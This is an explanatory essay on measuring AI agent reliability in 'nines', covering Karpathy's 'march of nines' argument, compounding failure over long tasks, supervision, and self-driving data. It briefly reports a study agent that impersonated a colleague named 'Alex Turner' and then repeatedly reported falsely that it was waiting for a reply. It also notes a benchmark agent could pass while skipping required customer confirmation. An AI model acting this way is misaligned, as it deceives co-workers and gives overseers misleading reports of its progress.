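# Nines of Reliability and the Pace of AI Agent Autonomy

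## What is a "nine" of reliability, and why would unsupervised agents need several?

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Engineers use nines to measure the reliability of mainframe computers, data centres and electricity supply. The term has entered discussions of AI through the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who argues that AI agents are a decade away rather than a year, partly because each additional nine takes as much work as the one before.

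### Agents and supervision

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no standard definition of an AI agent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more workable definition, in which an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages. By this definition, a program that drafts and sends an email is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts one is not.

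A supervised agent proposes an action, and a person approves or corrects it before it takes effect. An unsupervised agent acts without that review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work either way. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model screens the actions instead of a person, so the agent is unsupervised.

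An agent can do part of a job unsupervised and have the rest supervised. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents in auto mode work through the night without anyone watching the individual edits. Engineers review the finished code changes in the morning, before they go into the company's shared code.

Approving every action gets harder as tasks get longer. In a study of its customers' traffic, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approving each action in a long chain impossible. It recommends approval checkpoints matched to an action's risk and reversibility, along with monitoring and review in batches.

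The usual measure of an agent is its task success rate (also called accuracy or pass@1), the share of attempts at a set of tasks that succeed. The definition of success varies by test. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which success depends on the final state of a database. In one job, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair but, if the shop allows only one of the two, prefers whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both sums of money the customer asked about. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass without getting the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules. The success rate also ignores the size of a failure, so a refund that never goes out and a refund to a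 thousand wrong people each count as one failed task.

### Counting failures

The number of nines depends on the failure rate f:

n = −log₁₀(f)

Turned round, as in *Nines and sigmas* (2019), n nines means a failure probability of 10^(−n).

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 |

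In a data centre the percentages usually refer to time, and five nines leave about five minutes of downtime a year. For agents they refer to tasks. The scale takes fractions too: 95% is 1.3 nines, 80% is 0.7, and a coin-flip 50% is 0.3. (The second decimal means little. *Nines and sigmas* treats the whole measure as crude, good to one significant figure.)

A 99% reliable system is called ten times better than a 90% reliable one, though the difference is nine percentage points, because people who rely on it have a tenth as many failures to deal with. Suppose two agents each handle a million invoices, and one pays 900,000 correctly while the other pays 990,000. Somebody has to find and repair the wrong payments, which number 100,000 for the first agent and 10,000 for the second. If repairing the first agent's errors takes ten people, repairing the second's takes one. Going on to 99.9% raises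 the success rate by less than one percentage point, but it cuts the errors tenfold again, to 1,000.

The benefit of supervision can also be measured in nines. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, and a reviewer catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes. One task in a hundred still goes wrong, so the reviewer has raised reliability from one nine to two. Without a reviewer, the agent would have to get 99% of its tasks right to be as reliable. In *New Paper*, a summary of their research on agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe this as a reliability "discount" for tools whose output someone reviews. They would want three to five nines for high-stakes autonomous work.

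The size of the discount depends on the reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In an experiment it describes, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. By the formula above, that review provides about 0.06 of a nine. The automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, which is nearly one nine.

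The experiment has limitations. Anthropic was about to replace the prompts and had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may well check a command more carefully when it could delete their own files. The experiment also covered dangerous commands, not ordinary mistakes. Still, a supervisor who clicks "yes" by habit adds very little reliability, so an agent needs few extra nines to make up for losing that supervisor.

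### Long tasks

An agent rarely finishes a job in one step. It reads a file, runs a search, edits something, runs a test, and so on, perhaps hundreds of times. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the task needs all N steps, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
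| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the top row to argue that even a step accuracy most people would call exceptional is useless for long workflows. If each step fails with probability ε, the probability that all N steps succeed is (1 − ε)^N, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives a ceiling of e^(−εN) for it. The 37% recurs because a 1% failure rate over 100 steps and a 0.1% rate over 1,000 both give an expected number of failures, εN, of one, which puts the ceiling at 1/e, or 36.8%.

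A simple rule approximates the rest of the table. When failures are rare, a task of N steps fails about N times as often as a single step, so it has about log₁₀(N) fewer nines than each step. A hundred-step task has two fewer nines, so an agent needs 99.99% reliability at every step to finish 99% of such tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the formula to show that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task an agent can complete. Solving for the task length H at which an agent succeeds with probability s gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). With s at 50%, an agent with 99% step accuracy can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% about 690. The feasible task becomes ten times longer with a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look like stagnation on a chart of step accuracy.

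These calculations assume that steps fail independently, that the chance of failure stays the same, and that the agent never notices and repairs a mistake. Reliability engineers would say the formula assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far. Real agents break these assumptions in ways that can make them more or less reliable than the formula predicts.

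In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated business software. They also gave the models each job separately and multiplied those success rates to predict how often the models would complete the full chains. For chains of two jobs, the predicted and actual success rates were both about 84%. For chains of twenty, the formula predicted 41%, but the actual rate was 74%. (Both figures leave out two of the eleven twenty-job chains, which no model passed. Including them lowers the actual rate to 61%.) Part of the gap comes from the grading, which mostly checks the end of the chain, so a mistake partway through may not count. Wan and colleagues also think that failures cluster, meaning that a model that handles the early jobs in a given environment tends to handle the later ones. Clustered failures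 spoil fewer runs than the same number of failures scattered at random.

Other measurements suggest that the formula overestimates reliability. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average step accuracy on long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The paper interprets this as a rising hazard rate. That does not quite follow. The average seems to include runs that had already gone wrong, and the paper also found that agents rarely recover after an error, so some of the decline may be the lasting effects of early mistakes.

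*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tail. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In the 95 failed runs that a language model annotated for the paper, the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, a later message or observation contradicted the error before the end, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often agents catch their own errors.

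*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law. That seems right. The table above is a baseline that helps explain why reliability falls as tasks get longer, but it is a poor predictor of what a particular agent will do. The survey adds that even when results depart from this baseline, runs tend either to go fine or to derail completely.

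### Repeated attempts

Agents built on language models involve chance, so the same agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Two measures describe what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. For a task with success probability p per attempt, and independent attempts,

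pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

If an agent's success rate p is 80%, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.2^4, or 0.16%, so pass@4 is 99.8%. The chance that the same agent succeeds all four times is 0.8^4, so pass^4 is 41%. With a single attempt, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

The worked case assumes that every task has an 80% chance of success. If the agent instead always succeeded at four-fifths of the tasks and always failed at the rest, its average would still be 80%, but pass@4 and pass^4 would both be 80% too, because repeating a task would never change the result. Real agents fall between these two cases. In the retail half of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on single attempts about 61% of the time and on all eight attempts about 25% of the time. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the figure for all eight would have been 2%. On one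 set of 48 data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the model GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% right at least once in three attempts and 31% right every time.

Pass@k comes from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used it for short programs that come with automatic tests, where it makes sense because you can generate many candidates, run the tests and keep one that passes. In theory, four attempts raise the 80% agent from 0.7 of a nine to 2.8, but a person or a program still has to pick out the good attempt.

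A person who will not check the output gets no benefit from pass@k. For a single job, the relevant measure is the plain success rate. For a job the agent will repeat, it is pass^k, because every run takes effect, including the bad ones. An agent that has already sent a payment cannot discard that attempt and keep a better one, so Wan and colleagues treat all-of-five as the operationally relevant figure for agents whose calls have side effects. The 19 models in their study lie within seven percentage points of each other on best-of-five but spread over 44 on all-of-five.

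Evaluators often report an agent's performance on long tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run by itself.

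## What does the argument claim, and what follows from it?

Several people in the AI industry, including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, declared 2025 the "year of agents". Karpathy, another co-founder, who had led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, thought the phrase was too optimistic. He was already speaking of a "decade of agents" in a June 2025 talk at the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, quotes him on the difference between a demonstration and a product: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In the programming language Python, any() is true if at least one item on a list is true, and all() only if every item is. A demo therefore has to work only once, on a case its makers chose, while a product has to work on whatever its users bring to it.

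### The October 2025 interview

Karpathy gave the full argument in October, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel first asked what would take a decade. Karpathy said that by an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern, and that nobody would yet give an employee's job to Claude or to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, because "they just don't work". They lacked intelligence, handled too few kinds of input and could not operate a computer well. They also had no continual learning, so they did not retain what someone told them. None of these reasons involved nines. Patel then asked why fixing these problems would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong. The problems seemed solvable but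 difficult to him, which averaged out to a decade.

Karpathy brought up the nines more than an hour and a half later, when Patel asked why self-driving had taken so long. He recalled a ride around Palo Alto in 2014 in an early car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project. The drive was perfect and he thought the product was close, yet eleven years later he still considered self-driving unfinished. He said that where the consequences of failure are too serious, there is a large gap between demo and product, and closing it takes a "march of nines". A demo has only the first nine; a second, third, fourth and fifth remain, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, though he didn't know the exact number.

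He exempted vibe coding, his term for describing the software you want and letting an AI write it. That is fine for prototypes and personal tools, but one mistake in production code can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He thought the possible harm from bad software was "almost unbounded", and in that respect worse than a car crash.

At this point his argument conflates how often a system fails with how often it does serious damage. An agent might give up harmlessly on one task in ten and do serious damage on one in a million. It would then have one nine of reliability if all failures count and six if only serious damage counts, so it would be wrong to describe the remaining work as getting from the first nine to the fifth.

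Many listeners took the interview as a judgment on the whole industry. Fortune (2025) quoted the head of a prediction-market company who thought that if it didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy then wrote that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those discussed at San Francisco AI parties, but still more optimistic than those of AI sceptics. In the interview, he had called the technology miraculous and said he was reacting to forecasts of progress that were repeatedly too fast.

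### Four premises

To get from the march of nines to a slow arrival of unsupervised agents, four things have to hold:

1. Each nine costs the same amount of work.
2. People do that work at a steady rate.
3. Agents start from about one nine.
4. Unsupervised use needs many nines, perhaps five.

At Tesla's pace of two or three nines in five years, each nine takes 1.7 to 2.5 years, so the four nines after the first would take about 7 to 10 years, which is close to Karpathy's estimate of a decade. Karpathy doesn't do this calculation himself. He said only that the experience at Tesla reinforced his timelines, and his estimate doesn't depend on it, since he had already derived a decade from the abilities that agents lack. Even if the march of nines proved quick, autonomous agents would therefore still have to wait for continual learning.

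Constant work per nine sounds gloomy, but it is a fairly generous assumption. If each nine costs c units of work, then after W units the failure rate is

f = 10^(−W/c)

The same amount of work removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, however few remain. Many engineers would expect the last failures to take the most work to find.

We can't tell which is right from Karpathy's recollection of Tesla. To check whether each nine took the same amount of work, you would need to know when the team reached each one, and he gives only the total number reached in five years. His account would fit one year for the first nine and four for the second as well as two and a half years for each.

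The programmer and trainer Jason Gorman wavers between the two views in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026). From experience with high-integrity software, he argues, as Karpathy does, that getting from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as getting to 90% was, and that getting to 99.9% is as hard again. He says people often make the mistake of assuming that if a technology took N years to become 90% reliable, the last 10% will take only another 0.1N. A few paragraphs later, though, he writes that effort rises exponentially past a certain point and that nobody reaches perfect reliability.

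The two can be reconciled. The third nine adds a tenth as many percentage points as the second, so if both take the same work, each percentage point takes ten times as much. Constant work per nine therefore already looks like a wall on a chart with ordinary percentages along the bottom. If Gorman means that each nine takes more work than the one before, his claim is stronger, and his evidence for it is a general graph of effort against defects in conventional software. His practical conclusion requires only the weaker claim that the work per nine is constant. He suspects that there is an economic optimum for how long coding agents should run unchecked, and that a person is still in the loop when they reach it.

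### From work to calendar time

Even if every nine costs exactly the same work, it doesn't have to take the same time. Suppose an agent needs five more nines, and each would take two years at today's level of effort. That is ten years of work, and at steady effort it takes ten years. Now suppose effort doubles every year. After t years, the work done (in years at today's rate) is

∫₀ᵗ 2^s ds = (2^t − 1)/ln 2

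Setting this equal to 10 gives 2^t = 7.93, so t is about 3.0 years. The first of the five nines takes 15 months and the last a little over three. If effort grows by a factor g each year, the time for W years of work is t = ln(1 + W ln g)/ln g, which for ten years of work comes to:

| Growth in effort per year | Time to do ten years' work |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| 1.5× | 4.0 years |
| 2× | 3.0 years |
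| 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| 4.6× | 1.8 years |

Even if effort doubles each year for only two years and then stays flat at four times today's level, the ten years of work still take only 3.4 years.

Computing power is one rough measure of effort. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts a year's growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Those are the growth rates in the bottom two rows of the table.

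Those rows are not forecasts. The chips also serve customers and train models to do new things, and Epoch's totals don't separate out the share that goes into removing failures. Removing failures also takes people who can work out what went wrong, and time for rare failures to turn up. Measures of inputs can mislead badly, as another of Epoch's estimates shows. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Putting that rate into the formula gives five nines in just over six months, which is absurd because doubling the spending does not double the progress.

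A more cautious calculation allows for this by assuming that progress grows only with the square root of effort, so doubling the effort speeds up the work by 41%. Ten years of work then take 4.3 years. Computing power can also understate progress, because it leaves out better training methods, which get more from each chip.

Growth in effort matters even if Gorman is right about the wall. If the first nine takes two years of work and each later nine takes twice as much as the last, five nines take 62 years at a steady rate of effort. If effort doubles every year, they take about 5.5 years, because effort grows as fast as the work required and each nine takes roughly a year. The pace depends on how fast effort grows relative to the work each nine requires, and the phrase "march of nines" covers only the work required.

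In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with Karpathy's expectation that AI would go on changing at about its past rate. It seemed "rather crazy" to him to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025, given how much investment had grown and how much AI was already speeding up AI research. He also rejected Karpathy's view that data, hardware, algorithms and the other ingredients all have to improve together, arguing that extra effort on some can make up for a lack of progress in others. He wrote only briefly about the nines, saying that self-driving cars can always gain more of them but Waymo already works great.

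His objection is a good one against the decade estimate, but it doesn't change how much work each nine takes. If Tesla's effort also grew between 2017 and 2022, then its two or three nines in five years came from rising effort and would have taken longer at a steady rate. The pace Karpathy remembers would then already include some of the acceleration his critics want to add.

### Patel's objections

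Patel began by strengthening Karpathy's case. A human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without one would be hard to release. But an agent writes code constantly, so it produces seven years' worth of output in far less time. As with long tasks, a thousand times as much work requires three more nines to keep the number of failures per year the same. Karpathy agreed, and added that driving is only one of the thousands of things people do, while software engineering has far more ways to go wrong.

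Patel then gave reasons why the analogy with cars might fail. He suggested that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person in the road waving at traffic. Language models and related models that read images now provide these abilities without extra work. Putting an AI to work in a new field might therefore resemble taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

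Karpathy was "not 100% sure" that he agreed. He said the models were still fallible, had many gaps to fill, and did not generalise by magic. But he conceded that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in some ways, because it doesn't emerge from a more general system trained at scale. If driving was harder because it was a narrow problem, then the effort Tesla needed for each nine is too high an estimate for general models.

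Patel's example applies to the later nines as well as the first. The failures left at 99% reliability are mostly odd cases, and Karpathy described a product meeting "different pockets of behavior that need patching". A model that can work out what the waving person wants doesn't need a patch for that case. The number of patches that general intelligence saves has to be measured, and neither man offered any measurements.

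The remaining objections concerned speed and cost. A car has to react at once, so it needs a small, fast model, whereas an office agent can use a large, slow one. Another copy of a model also costs very little compared with another car. Karpathy thought the point about speed was roughly right, although serving a huge number of users would impose some limits. He conceded the point about cost almost completely, saying that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He added that software can change very quickly, so industry should adopt it much faster.

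Cheap copying speeds up the spread of a finished agent more than it speeds up the agent's development. It helps development to the extent that more copies in use reveal more failures, and a fix can reach every copy the same day. But more copies also multiply the damage from unfixed failures. Karpathy's other reservations were about law, insurance, public opinion, and the hidden staff who help driverless cars remotely. He also wondered what the equivalent for AI agents would be of people putting traffic cones on Waymos. These problems could delay an agent however reliable it is, and the march of nines doesn't account for them.

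### What counts as an agent

The disagreement over whether this was the year or the decade of agents was partly about what "agent" means. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he heard the interview. He was counting any model that runs tools in a loop, and by that definition good coding agents had already arrived. Karpathy meant a replacement for a human employee that learns on the job, which Willison (2025) says "definitely isn't happening in 2025". Mowshowitz also guessed that the definition mattered. He thought a decade was an eternity for agents, but found it less strange if an agent had to be more or less an artificial general intelligence, able to do any job a person can.

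Karpathy's caution still looked sound a year later by the stricter definition. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them met its standard for an employee. The trial covered only one employer's work and standard, but it is close to the test Karpathy proposed when he asked Patel to think about the people who work for him.

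The missing abilities would also make progress in nines uneven. Suppose one task in twenty depends on something the agent learned last week, and the agent can't retain it. Its success rate can't rise above 95%, or 1.3 nines, however much work goes into the other nineteen. Solving the memory problem would remove that limit at once. Reliability would stall and then jump, so the number of nines gained per year, measured during the stall or just after the jump, would poorly predict later progress.

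### Karpathy's view since the interview

Karpathy changed how he worked within weeks of the interview. In October he had complained that coding agents were no net help with nanochat, his small home-made version of ChatGPT, because they kept mistaking its unusual code for the standard kind. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports a January 2026 post in which he said he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, then reversed those proportions in December. He wrote that the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

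The Decoder overstated the change when it called this a complete reversal. Karpathy was already using Claude and Codex every day in October and found them extremely impressive. In January he still advised anyone with code that mattered to watch the agents "like a hawk". They no longer made simple syntax errors, but they made conceptual ones like those of a hasty junior developer, such as building on a wrong assumption without checking it.

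He went further on the *No Priors* podcast of 20 March 2026, saying he didn't think he had typed a line of code since December. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) also quotes this remark. In the Versolexis transcript, he says he aims to remove himself as the bottleneck so that more agents can run for longer without him. One night he left an agent to tune the training of a small language model, a job he had done many times and thought he had done well. By morning it had found improvements he had missed.

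He also gave several cautions in the same interview. He said the method suits work with an objective measure of success, since you can't hand over the search for a result you can't evaluate. Talking to an agent felt to him like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a ten-year-old at once. He described the whole arrangement as "bursting at the seams" and said anyone who tried to go too far ahead with it would end up with something of no net use. He had let an agent run the lights, heating and security system in his house, but had not given it his email or calendar. He said this was mainly for security and privacy reasons, and partly because other projects had distracted him.

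By the end of April, Karpathy was describing December as a step change in reliability. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he recalls asking for larger and larger pieces of code and being unable to remember the last time he had corrected one. He kept his exemption for vibe coding, but for serious software he recommended what he calls agentic engineering, in which people write the specifications, inspect the changes and control what the agents may touch. To show why, he described a payment bug in an app he had built. An agent had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which looks sensible but fails when a customer pays with a different address from the one they log in with.

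These reports are hard to reconcile with a steady march. If the share of his requests that needed correction fell from, say, one in five to one in fifty, he gained a full nine in weeks, which had taken Tesla about two years. But he gives no failure rates, and he was one expert judging his own side projects, where mistakes do little harm. He may have seen a jump from less than one nine to somewhat more than one, which would still leave most of the march ahead.

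In March, Karpathy said that people inside the leading AI companies have a large financial stake in the technology and can't speak with complete freedom. In May, he joined Anthropic, one of those companies. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on Claude's initial training. If the team succeeds, the effort that goes into each nine will grow faster than it did at Tesla.

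## What does self-driving show about the cost of each nine?

The idea of the march of nines came from self-driving cars, which have been in development long enough to test it. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy dated the first demonstrations to 1986, when a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. He had a perfect ride in a Waymo prototype in about 2014. In October 2020 Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service to the general public, in the suburbs of Phoenix, where its cars covered only 74,000 driverless miles that year. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

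About six years passed between the perfect demo and a driverless service in one quiet suburban area, and nearly six more before the service reached its present size. We can't work out from these dates when self-driving reached each nine. We need failure rates over many years for that, and the longest public series comes from California.

### Disengagements

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes these as times when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The table shows the average miles between disengagements for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

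| Year | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | 160 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | – |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 1,627 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | – |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 60,682 |

Waymo (2019) reported that its distance between disengagements doubled in 2018. The distance rose a little in 2019 (Claims Journal, 2020) and more than doubled in 2020 (The Robot Report). From 2017 to 2020 Waymo gained 0.7 of a nine, or about one nine every four years.

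Waymo's average distance between disengagements then fell, as its disengagements rose from 21 in 2020 to 292 in 2021. In *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*, Hawkins connects the increase with a new vehicle. At its 2020 rate, Waymo would have driven 8.7 million miles in 2021 before reaching 292 disengagements, nearly as many miles as all the companies testing in California drove in 2025. The distance had partly recovered by 2023, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*. In Consumer Watchdog's 2025 data, Waymo's test cars still went only two-thirds as far between disengagements as in 2020.

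Waymo's disengagement figures probably got worse because companies don't have to report disengagements on miles driven under a deployment permit. Once Waymo's cars could manage an area without a safety driver, much of the driving there dropped out of the figures. What remained was testing, probably of newer vehicles on harder roads. Waymo was removing its safety drivers during those years, so its driving is unlikely to have got worse.

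Zoox comes closest to an even march. It gained one nine between 2017, when Claims Journal (2018) reported 14 disengagements in 2,244 miles, and 2020. It gained another 1.6 nines by 2025, so both periods work out at about three years per nine. (The path between those dates was bumpier, and the figure was higher in 2023 than in 2025.)

Zoox's later nines took far more driving than its first, though. Its test cars drove 102,521 miles in California in 2020 and 1.2 million in 2025, more than 500 times its 2017 total. The number of failures to investigate changed much less, from 14 disengagements in 2017 to 63 in 2020 and 20 in 2025. A car that fails a tenth as often has to drive ten times as far to produce the same number of failures. Karpathy's claim that each nine takes constant work could therefore be true of fixing faults but not of the driving needed to find them.

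All these figures are shaky. The technology writer Brad Templeton calls disengagements a "messy" statistic in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, because teams report different things and some disengagements matter much more than others. The Robot Report points out that each company decides for itself what counts. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, reported no disengagements in 2023, the year it stopped operating because of safety and regulatory problems.

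Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why even honest disengagement reports can mislead. They had earlier used 51 months of Waymo's disengagements to fit models of reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers fix its faults. They consider forecasts from such models useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and sometimes driver and car both miss a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, the driver may also trust it more and watch it less, so takeovers can fall without the car getting safer. Even when the trend is good, an update could sharply raise the failure rate, and a forecast based on the trend would not reflect this until the next failure.

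*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a better method than counting disengagements. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over, and counted the cases that would have ended in contact with another road user. California has since dropped disengagement reports because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules instead require reports of system failures that affect the driving.

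### Tesla's series

Karpathy remembered two or three nines at Tesla, but this can't be confirmed from the California reports. In 2017, the year he joined, Tesla tested no cars in California in autonomous mode as state law defined it. According to Claims Journal, Tesla used simulation, test tracks and a "shadow mode" in its customers' cars.

The best public substitute is in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR took the average distance between disengagements of Tesla's software from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. It gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway. A version that averaged 100 miles between disengagements would average 150 minutes. A system with a constant hazard rate has a 50% chance of failing within ln 2, or about 0.69, times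 its average time between failures, so that version would have a 50% time horizon of 104 minutes.

Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months. A nine requires 3.3 doublings, so each would take 5.5 years at that rate, more than twice as long as Karpathy's recollection implies. METR found that progress in every field it examined was exponential or slightly faster, so Tesla's nines would arrive at even or slightly shrinking intervals. METR also warns that owners may use the software only where they expect it to work well. If they use it on harder roads as it improves, the measurements will understate its progress. In the same study, time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months.

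Where takeovers became rarer, a nine took roughly three to five and a half years. It is still unclear whether later nines take longer. Zoox's and Tesla's figures roughly fit a pattern in which each nine takes the same amount of time. Waymo's figures suggest a slowdown, but the change in which miles it had to report could explain that.

### Crashes

Crash rates don't depend on a safety driver's judgment, and they include the driverless miles that disengagement reports leave out. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles up to October 2023, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. By mid-2024, after about 22 million miles, the reduction was 73%, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. Waymo put it at 82% after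 170 million miles in December 2025, and the figure was the same after 220 million miles in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) and after 271 million in June.

On this measure, Waymo has stayed about three-quarters of a nine better than human drivers since 2023. These are running totals, so they change slowly, but a big improvement would still have shown up. If Waymo had halved its injury crashes relative to human drivers over the 100 million miles since December 2025, the total would have risen from 82% to about 85%.

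Better software can reduce Waymo's crash count only to a limited extent, because Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Waymo has only 48% fewer of these than human drivers would, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo had 2 crashes involving no other vehicle, where human drivers would have had 72, which makes it about 1.6 nines better in that category.

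Waymo's reduction in serious injuries compared with human drivers was 85% after 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and 95% after 271 million. That is a gain of almost half a nine, while the rate of ordinary injury crashes relative to human drivers barely changed. But the 95% figure is based on about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, and two more would lower the reduction to 91%. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

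An independent study supports the general picture. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers.

### How much of the time went on reliability?

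California's regulators approved driverless taxi services in San Francisco in August 2023, when Waymo's crash rate was already far below that of human drivers. Yet driverless taxi trips in the state stayed under half a million miles a month until mid-2024, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. By September 2025 they had reached nearly five million. This tenfold growth came without a clear improvement in injury crashes, so something else must have been holding the service back. (Crash rates do miss some reliability problems, such as cars that stop and block a street, and some of the delay may have gone on fixing those.)

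Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had very few cars because they weren't economical, once you counted the investment as well as operation and maintenance. The cars are also limited to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo has nevertheless expanded fairly quickly in new cities. In Los Angeles, it drove 140,000 driverless miles in 2023 and five million in 2024. This fits Patel's view of how quickly a working self-driving car can be introduced in a new city.

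California banned self-driving vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds until April 2026, when it adopted the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Before then, a driverless truck could not legally use the state's roads, however many nines of reliability it had. For ordinary cars, companies must log 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before they can test without one, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Waymo's test cars covered that distance every five or six days in 2025, so a company of its size can meet the mileage requirement quickly.

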